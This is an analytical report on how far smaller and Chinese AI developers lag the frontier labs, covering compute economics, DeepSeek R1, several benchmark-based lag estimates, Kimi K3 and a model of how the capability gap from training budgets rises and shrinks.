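# What Changes if Smaller AI Developers Catch Up with the Leading Ones

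## What does it mean for smaller developers to catch up, and which strategies assume they will not?

A few leading developers, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and spend far more on them than anyone else. The frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached at a given date. Other developers, many of them Chinese, have smaller budgets and reproduce the frontier's capabilities later. The lag is the number of months between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its appearance in a follower's model. For strategy, catching up means that the lag falls to zero or becomes too short for the leader to gain much from it. Much investment, export policy and safety law assumes that this will not happen soon.

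### How developers train and run a model

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, which is set by training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, divides training into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training turns this base model into something useful, using further examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

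Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Researchers usually approximate it as C = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights the model uses on each token (word fragment) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Inference compute is the computing power the finished model needs to answer its users. Reasoning models need a lot of it because they write out long intermediate working before they answer. Developers also need chips for experiments that test new ideas. These experiments account for most of the compute spending at AI companies, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI.

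Money has bought capability so far largely because it pays for training compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied what explained the scores of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. At the frontier, training compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50 percent of questions right to about 69 percent. Over that period, the best model's training compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while improvements in method shared by all developers were worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

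In the same data, the compute that major developers needed to reach one modest fixed score below the frontier fell 50-fold. Spending advanced the frontier, while better methods reduced the compute needed for the capabilities behind it. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. However, the data stop in early 2025, and the safety report finds that more recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, which a count of pre-training operations largely omits.

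Capabilities can also pass from one developer to another more directly. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify it. A closed model is available only through services run by its developer or the developer's partners. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that open-weight models are not fully open source, since the developer may keep the training data private. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its own R1 model to train several smaller ones this way. In Epoch AI's tabulation, R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent. A follower can also distill a rival's model if the rival sells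 access to it.

### Three gaps under one name

People who say the gap is closing may be comparing leading developers with smaller ones, closed models with open-weight ones, or American models with Chinese ones. These comparisons measure different gaps, but they overlap because many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies with modest budgets.

The gap between leading and smaller developers is a gap in resources. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. This gap is the one that matters for prices and market concentration.

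The gap between closed and open-weight models depends on what companies choose to release. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and, two days later, launched the closed GPT-5. Epoch AI scores the open model at 141 and the closed one at 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. The same company made both with the same chips, so the difference is not evidence about whether developers with small budgets can catch up. Companies also change their release policies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for open models in July 2024, but Meta later backed away from them, while Baidu moved toward them after DeepSeek's success. The open-weight lag matters most for misuse, because a developer cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded. Epoch AI measured the lag at four months on average in early 2026, and at six to seven months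 for hacking skills in an October entry on its page *Open-weight models*.

The gap between American and Chinese models depends on access to chips as well as on money. It is different from the gap between open and closed models, because Chinese developers release both kinds. In April 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 with open weights, and it scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than Qwen 3.6 Plus, a closed model that Alibaba had released about three weeks earlier. The national gap is also different from the gap between large and small developers, because many small developers are American or European. Judging whether export controls work therefore means looking at Chinese models, both open and closed, while judging the risk of a criminal running a dangerous model at home means looking at open-weight models from any country.

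### Fast followers and fixed-budget developers

"Smaller developer" covers a very wide range. Fast followers have perhaps a tenth of a leading developer's computing power and reproduce its capabilities some months later. These are still large companies. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 advanced chips, and Ho estimates that junior researchers there earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, like the leaders, use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

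A fixed-budget developer keeps its spending constant while the leaders' spending grows. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, call the resulting models "meek". Their example is a training budget of $1,000, which at the price they assume initially buys about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one thirty-thousandth of what DeepSeek used for V3. They expect hardware to improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so the effective compute that $1,000 buys would nearly quadruple each year. Leading developers get the same gains and also raise their investment about 3.6-fold a year.

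Real projects fall at many points between these two. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports training a 32-billion-parameter model in about 56 days on 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at rental prices. At the smaller end, *PocketRL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for a 7-billion-parameter model on a single consumer graphics card. This is only post-training and requires an existing base model, so a developer of this size depends on what larger ones choose to give away.

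The two groups need to be kept separate because the best-known claims about catching up each concern only one of them. Ho argues that over the next few years, efficiency and imitation will narrow fast followers' tenfold disadvantage in compute but probably not erase it. Gundlach and colleagues consider developers with fixed budgets and argue that, in the long run, the returns to extra compute diminish until even exponential growth in spending yields little advantage over them. Both could be right. A company such as DeepSeek, with thousands of chips, could stay a few months behind the leaders whether or not a developer with $1,000 ever gets close.

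### DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

DeepSeek, a fast follower based in Hangzhou, put the question on the agenda on 20 January 2025 when it published R1, a reasoning model to compete with OpenAI's o1, the first model of that kind. It released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, along with smaller distilled models and a paper on the method. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI compared R1 and o1 on the 11 tests for which DeepSeek had quoted both scores, and o1 won six. He thought o1 was somewhat better overall, because companies tend to publish the tests on which their own models do well. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of output and OpenAI charged $60, a difference that Erdil attributed mostly to OpenAI's profit margins.

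R1 began as V3, a general model that DeepSeek had released the month before. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), sets out what came next. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model produced a group of 16 answers. A simple program gave each answer a reward, r, for a correct result in the right format, and then calculated the answer's advantage over the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

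Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. No human had to write example reasoning for the system to copy. During training, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The result was a prototype, R1-Zero, whose output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added curated examples and further rounds of training.

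V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule above gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1, including the reinforcement learning. Its estimate for o1 is ten times as high, at 4 × 10²⁵, but this is speculative because OpenAI has not published the number and the estimate assumes that o1 was built from the earlier GPT-4o with little extra compute. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B allows a firmer comparison. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta needed 30.84 million chip-hours to train that model, which is no better than V3, while DeepSeek needed 2.788 million for V3 on inferior chips.

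The dollar figures were more contentious. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour to get $5.576 million. Some commentators took this for the price of building a frontier model. Others suspected that DeepSeek had made it up, but two checks of the chip-hours suggest otherwise. Erdil found the reported hours consistent with the model's design and, if anything, high. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict a similar total, 2.5 million chip-hours, for such a model.

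The training cost in DeepSeek's own V3 report excludes earlier research, trial experiments and salaries, so it is not the full cost of developing the model. The newsletter Interconnects, in *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, warned readers not to treat the cost of the last training run as the cost of a frontier model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* noted that estimates for the whole V3 project run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

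The $294,000 in that headline comes from a revised version of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, and it covers only the step from V3 to R1. Erdil had guessed about $1 million for this step, so in this case the outside estimate was too high. The January paper did not give the number of answers per training step, so Erdil used settings from DeepSeek's earlier work that implied 65,536. The revised paper gives 512.

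Press reports in January said that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models, but accepted that V3's training data, taken from the web, would have included AI-written text. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a *Nature* news story that Scientific American reprinted, reports that one referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not rule out that R1 was trained on OpenAI's outputs, but thought other labs' replications had shown that this was not needed to explain R1's performance.

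The stock market reacted on Monday 27 January, a week after R1 came out and a month after DeepSeek had published the $5.576 million figure. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, closed 16.9 percent lower. The company lost roughly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street. Reuters (2025) put it at more than double the previous record, which Nvidia had set the September before. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1 percent, but the Milwaukee Independent reported that most American stocks rose that day, so the selling was fairly concentrated in companies whose value depended on AI spending. Investors worried that a model built with fewer and cheaper chips had undercut the case for that spending. R1 was weaker evidence for this than they feared, because it showed that a well-equipped follower could reproduce a known result within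 months with much less compute, but not what it costs to reach such a result first.

### The assumptions at stake

Much of current strategy rests on a handful of beliefs about the lag and what it is good for.

- Capital is a lasting advantage. Mertens and colleagues hold a version of this: developers without superior access to compute will probably fall behind at the frontier. The sums involved could be very large, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, projected in mid-2024 that a new model might come to cost upwards of $100 billion, as ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* recalled.

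- Restricting chips restricts capability. American export controls depend on this, and DeepSeek's own chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has lent it support by naming bans on advanced chips, and not money, as the company's problem.

- Regulating a few large developers is enough. Lawmakers who set compute thresholds, which are rules that apply only to models trained with more than a stated amount of compute, act on this belief. Gundlach and colleagues give the lines as 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in the United States.

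- Dangerous capabilities stay in few hands long enough for everyone else to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reasons this way about hacking in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which treats the lag as time to act before today's frontier capabilities become available without the same safeguards. That interval is the preparation window.

- A lead can be spent on safety or turned into national power. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a careful organisation far enough ahead would gain time for safety research. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, finds the national version in the public statements of US Vice President JD Vance, OpenAI and Google, and argues against it.

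## How far behind are smaller developers now?

The best open-weight model is about three months behind the closed ones, according to the most recent estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Other 2026 estimates range from under two months to ten months. Analysts use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another, so a lag is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

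All of these estimates are based on the best model that any follower has released. In practice, that model comes from a fast follower such as Moonshot, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). A typical small developer is further behind, and one with a fixed budget is further behind still.

### Counting a lag

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. R1 followed 130 days (about 4.3 months) later, on 20 January 2025. On several tests, o1-preview was the first model to reach certain scores, and R1 was the first open-weight model to reach them. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), an analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML coding test, uses this pair to separate two questions.

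The backward-looking lag starts from a follower's model and counts back to the first closed model that was as good. The forward-looking lag starts from a leader's model and counts forward until an open-weight model matches it. Both are 4.3 months for o1-preview, released in September 2024, and R1, released in January 2025. The backward-looking lag could be measured on the day R1 came out, but the forward-looking lag was a forecast until then. It is always a forecast for the newest closed models, which no follower has matched yet, so most published figures are backward-looking.

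The lag in this episode is longer than 4.3 months if "as good as" means something stricter. On an average of several reasoning tests compiled by the research firm SemiAnalysis, R1 scored 12.1 points below OpenAI's model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek closed this gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, a lag of 8.5 months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports that no open-weight model had caught up with o1 after 11 months on WeirdML, a test made up of unusual machine-learning problems.

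The lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Measuring on release day gives the shortest lag, and averaging over every day gives a longer one.

### Epoch AI's index

Different models take different tests, which makes them hard to compare over several years. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a pseudonymous analyst's essay, explains how it works. Each test has a difficulty D and a slope s, each model has a capability C, and the model's expected score on the test is

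score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent on it, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Epoch AI finds the values of capability (C), difficulty (D) and slope (s) that best predict all the scores on record, so nobody has to decide by hand how much each test counts. On the resulting scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

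In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best models by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points on its index of benchmark scores. In May 2026 it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, for the year so far, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. It tested this by resampling the benchmark scores many times and recalculating the index each time, counting the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

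That is a generous rule, since a model can lose 94 times out of 100 and still count as having caught up. If the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher, the average lag grows from four months to six. The 8-point gap also suggests the longer lag. Epoch AI compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because it compares an average over nearly three years with one over five months, and lags vary a lot within such periods. In a separate comparison of countries, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The 14-month lag ran from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the first Chinese model that beat it, in May 2024.

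The estimated lag is seven months for China but three or four for open-weight models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The estimates differ partly because the country comparison used a stricter rule, treating two models as equal only if they were within one point of each other. American open-weight models, especially Meta's, also shortened the open-weight lag in the early years. When the WeirdML team repeated its analysis with Chinese models alone, the results since July 2024 were basically the same as for all open-weight models, but before that the Chinese gap was notably larger.

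### Public and private tests

The WeirdML team's study covers 17 tests, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. For most tests, the team set thresholds every five percentage points and recorded when the first closed model and the first open-weight model passed each one, which produced about 110 measured gaps. Open-weight models were four to six months behind closed models on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. In both groups, the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since.

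The most likely reason for the difference is training to the test. Public questions and answers can end up in the training data, and a developer can keep adjusting a model until its score on a well-known test rises. Every developer has a motive to do this, but the study suggests that followers do it more. The leading companies have more business customers, which gives them more feedback from real work, and they depend less on test scores for attention. If followers do train to the test more, the gap on real work may be larger than even private tests show, although the team calls this speculation.

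Some of the difference has other causes, all of which would exaggerate the lag. People who run private tests do not want to send their questions to a Chinese developer's own servers, so they often use another company that hosts the open-weight model and promises to keep no data. These hosts sometimes run a model with small faults that lower its scores. Closed models may also have had an advantage on some private tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, send their questions to the closed developers' own services to test their models.

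The 17-test study's counting method also makes its lags longer than Epoch AI's. It counts the age of every gap that a follower closes, including old ones, while Epoch AI looks only for the most recent frontier model that a follower has matched. One reader asked why the study showed Kimi K2.5 as ten months behind on one private test when it had scored close to much newer closed models. The authors replied that the model's release had closed a gap that had been open for about ten months, but that the model itself was less far behind.

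### The US government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, avoids the hosting problem by downloading the weights and running the models itself. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old.

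CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, evaluates an open-weight model from a company with only $105 million in revenue in 2025. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months or less. CAISI found the model's overall capability similar to GPT-5.2's, from December 2025, which makes the lag six months. The scores from the two evaluations, in percent, show where they differ.

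| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competitions (three tests) | 96–97 | 96–99 | 92–95 | 96–100 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to public software | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language (private) | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2, visual puzzles (semi-private) | 46 | not listed | 63 | 79 |

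On the public tests, the Chinese models score within a few points of the American ones and are sometimes ahead. On PortBench, an unpublished test that CAISI wrote, they score little more than half as high as GPT-5.5. The gap also varied by test, though by less, when CAISI (2025) evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3 percent to GPT-5's 89.8 on a test of academic knowledge, and 56.2 percent to GPT-5's 63.0 on software repair.

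CAISI combines its scores with a simpler form of item response theory, in which the chance of solving a task depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. V4 scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A model that scores 200 points higher than another has about three times the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly 13 times V4's.

Sceptics can object that outsiders cannot check the tests this verdict depends on. CAISI is also part of a government that sees Chinese AI as competition. Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation* (2026) complains more broadly that many people who shape the discussion of AI have incentives to play down the best open models.

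In its defence, CAISI says that it fixed its list of nine tests before seeing any results and that only two of them were private. To show that it was running V4 properly, it used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond. It also tested GLM-5.2 with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, which raised the model's mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent.

This is a good answer to the accusation that CAISI picked its tests to make V4 look bad or ran the model badly, but it doesn't address the weighting. CAISI gives each of the five fields equal weight. For V4, ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning, and one set of challenges was the only test of hacking. Those two and PortBench, which is half of software engineering, are the tests on which V4 trailed most, and they carry about half the total weight of the nine tests. A different but equally reasonable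 weighting would have produced a shorter lag.

For the same reason, the change from eight months in April to six in June does not prove that the gap narrowed. The two figures come from different sets of tests, because CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include no abstract-reasoning test. But the six-month figure has independent support. SemiAnalysis used an entirely different set of tests from CAISI and also found that GLM-5.2 was the open-weight model that caught up with GPT-5.2.

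### SemiAnalysis and faster catch-up

Cloutier and colleagues think no single set of tests can cover the whole history of language models, because developers master each test within a few years and then stop caring about it. So they divide that history into three eras and choose tests for each. Within an era, they scale the scores on each test so that the best is 100, average them across tests, and measure how long open-weight models take to overtake the first important closed model.

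In the early scaling era, the starting model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 75.7. Meta's Llama 2 scored only 39.9, and open-weight models did not catch up until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The reasoning era began with o1-preview, and catching up took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, the starting model was Claude Opus 4.5, and Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months. The firm concludes that the catch-up time has halved with each era.

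There are only two comparisons across the three eras, and the result depends on which model is used as the starting point. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the firm's own agent tests. If GPT-5.2 is the starting model, the catch-up time fell from 8.5 months to six, a drop of less than a third.

The leaders also release models much more often than they used to. SemiAnalysis puts the average interval between frontier releases at 120 days in the reasoning era and 51 days in the agent era. At those rates, the leaders released about two models in the 8.5 months followers took to match o1-preview, and about three in the 4.8 months followers took to match Opus 4.5. Followers reach a given capability sooner than before, but they are no closer to the leaders' latest model when the gap is measured in releases.

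### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4 and more than any earlier open-weight model, and it could take in a million tokens at once. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the launch as a shock to people who had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lag.

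In its first tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored close to the leading models and sometimes above them. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave chinese dominate open frontier models* (2026) reports that K3 scored 57 points on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, just behind the top two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 came first in the evaluator Arena's ranking of models by the web pages they build, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. On Moonshot's own list of 35 tests, K3 was ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. All three models were less than two months old.

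scaling01 went through the 35 tests and found that 24 of them measured either vision or work as an agent. None measured the handling of very long texts, and none was a demanding mathematics test. The Artificial Analysis index also leans towards agents and short coding problems, which make up 58 percent of it. When Epoch AI ran K3 on FrontierMath, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

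K3's lag depends heavily on the measure. scaling01 calculates a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index. In the same essay, scaling01 uses early results to compute a preliminary score of 155.5 on Epoch AI's index, with a 90 percent interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That score puts K3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, with a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Raschka calculates a lag of 95 days, counting from the release of the weights and using a different Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time.

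K3 had reached the frontier in some kinds of coding but was still months behind in general capability. *On Kimi K3* (thezvi, 2026) points out that K3's preliminary score lies exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, which makes the launch look less like a break with the past. Cloutier and colleagues reached a similar view from daily use. K3 may beat Fable 5 on their own combination of tests, but SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable for their work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

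### Models that developers hold back

Each of these measurements counts from a closed model's release, although the developer may have had the model for months. Anthropic's employees were using a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. Anthropic launched it for a restricted group on 7 April, and the general public got a comparable model, Fable 5, only in June. Epoch AI says its figures may understate the gap, both because they leave out unreleased models and because followers do worse on private tests.

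When leading developers hold models back, the true lag is longer than the measured one, but these delays may not be the only reason the measured lag has shrunk. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February, the delay before Fable 5 was only about 114 days.

Mythos Preview also allows a rough check on a forecast of when Chinese models will catch up. scaling01 estimated the model's score on Epoch AI's index at 161, against 160 for Fable 5, and in July extended the Chinese trends to that level. The trend for all Chinese models would reach it in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's April launch. Moonshot's steeper trend would reach it in late December 2026, after 8.6 months, with a 90 percent range beginning on 7 November.

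Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and the model scored above Fable 5 in Raschka's comparison. If Fable 5 and Mythos Preview are that close, an open-weight model matched Mythos just under seven months after its launch, slightly earlier than the forecast range. The lag is more than eight months if measured from February, when Anthropic's staff had Mythos. This check is only approximate, because Raschka used the Artificial Analysis scale, and K3 had looked stronger on that firm's tests than on Epoch AI's.

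### The autumn of 2026

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving its existing K3 base much more reinforcement learning, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). When it launched in October, it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. No open-weight model had come so close to the top before.

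K3 scored 57 on the same index in July, and K3.1 Pro is the better model. Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions of this index, so its scores can be used to compare models in the same month but not to measure progress over time. Raschka therefore used the firm's Progress Index, on which K3.1 Pro had 337 points on 3 December and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 points and was 177 days behind, about three months further behind than Moonshot's. Amazon is far richer than Moonshot, so a large budget alone does not produce a short lag.

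Other autumn figures were lower than those from the spring, or about the same. In September Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) reported an estimate of four months by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave the difference in performance as around 3 percent, the lowest on record. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg analysts had put it at 6 percent in June and 9 percent in May. These percentages are hard to convert into months. On a test with a maximum score, the difference can shrink just because the leaders have little room left to improve.

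### Is the gap growing or shrinking?

The evidence for a growing gap is mostly older. The 17-test study, which found the gap widening from January 2025, appeared before K3 and reported that DeepSeek V4 had so far shortened the lag less than expected. The signs of a shrinking gap come mainly from models released since April 2026. They include SemiAnalysis's third era and a shorter lag in hacking skills. Import AI (2026) reports that the UK's AISI put that lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. The gap may have widened through 2025 and narrowed since, so both findings could be correct.

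Raschka's longer series is a reason for caution about any trend. On release day, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, R1 was 130 days behind, K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64, so the first and last gaps are almost the same. The size of the gap also depends on the tests used. R1 had the longest lag of these four, yet the 17-test study found its smallest gap around R1's release. Llama 3.1 is an even clearer example, since on WeirdML it took more than a year to match GPT-4.

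The size of the lag is clearer than whether it is growing or shrinking. On public tests, the best follower is now about two to four months behind when it releases a model. On tests that developers cannot prepare for, results from the spring and early summer of 2026 suggest a lag of six to ten months. K3.1 Pro came out later and may have shortened that lag, but its good results so far are mostly on the kind of public test where followers have always looked strongest. Counting the lag from the day a leader's own staff first use a model adds some months to either figure.

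## Will small budgets catch up in the long run?

The best followers stay within months of the frontier, but their budgets grow along with the leaders'. Gundlach and colleagues expect even a developer with a fixed budget to end up with nearly the same capabilities as the leaders, because extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains. According to a 2026 paper from the same MIT research group, this holds for capability measures with a ceiling but fails for nearly all measures without one.

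### Loss falls as a power of compute

The original argument measures capability by loss, the number that pre-training is designed to reduce. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A language model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each correct token, averaged over all the tokens in a text. Lower is better. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69, while one that gave each 10 percent would have a loss of 2.30.

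Loss falls along a fairly predictable curve as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues use this version, in which C is effective compute in FLOP:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable. Ten times the compute removes 30 percent of the loss above that level, whether a developer goes from $1,000 to $10,000 or from $100 million to $1 billion. The richer developer pays 100,000 times as much for its step but reduces its loss by only about a sixth as much, because it has already removed most of the loss that training can remove.

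### The gap rises, peaks and shrinks

Two developers each start with $1,000, which buys 10²⁰ FLOP. Both gain 1.4-fold a year from better hardware and 2.8-fold from better algorithms, but only the leader also raises its spending, by a factor of 3.57 a year. That factor is the growth in training compute between 2010 and 2022, about fivefold a year, divided by the 1.4-fold hardware gain.

The fixed-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year, and the leader's grows 3.92 × 3.57 = 14-fold. The floor is the same for both and cancels out. After t years, the difference in loss is

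gap = 1070 × (3.92^t × 10²⁰)^(−0.155) − 1070 × (14^t × 10²⁰)^(−0.155)

Both developers start with a loss of 1070 × (10²⁰)^(−0.155) = 0.85 above the floor. Each year multiplies that amount by 3.92^(−0.155) = 0.809 for the fixed-budget developer and by 14^(−0.155) = 0.664 for the leader. The formula then shortens to

gap = 0.85 × (0.809^t − 0.664^t)

| Years | Leader's budget | Fixed-budget developer's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
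|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3.3 | about $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

The leader pulls ahead at first because it removes 34 percent of its remaining loss each year, against 19 percent for the other developer. But 34 percent of a small remainder is soon less than 19 percent of a larger one. The gap peaks when the two developers are improving equally fast. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the date:

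t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) = 0.658 / 0.197 = 3.3 years

Murray puts the peak at roughly five years in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, an article from MIT's business school, but the paper's equation gives 3.3 years.

The size of the budget affects when this interval starts, not how long it lasts. It starts in the year when that budget was enough to train the best model of the day, which for $1,000 was 2017. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and the leaders' advantage over a developer with that budget would have peaked in the early to mid 2020s. *AI* (2026), a research brief on the paper from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, suggests that the largest advantages of huge training budgets may already have arrived.

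The timing is sensitive to the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the peak comes after nine or ten years. If the leader's budget kept growing 3.57-fold a year, it would reach $113 trillion after 20 years, roughly what the whole world produces in a year, so the growth has to slow long before then. When Gundlach and colleagues modeled growth that slows or stops after five years, the gap hardly changed, because by then the leader was getting little from extra compute.

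### How much a small gap is worth

A gap of 0.20 means that the leader's model gives the correct token about 22 percent more probability than the other model does, on a geometric average. After ten years the difference is about 9 percent. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal observer who sees both models' probabilities would need to identify the better model with a 5 percent chance of error. The observer would need 2.65 divided by the gap, or about 13 tokens at the peak and 30 after ten years.

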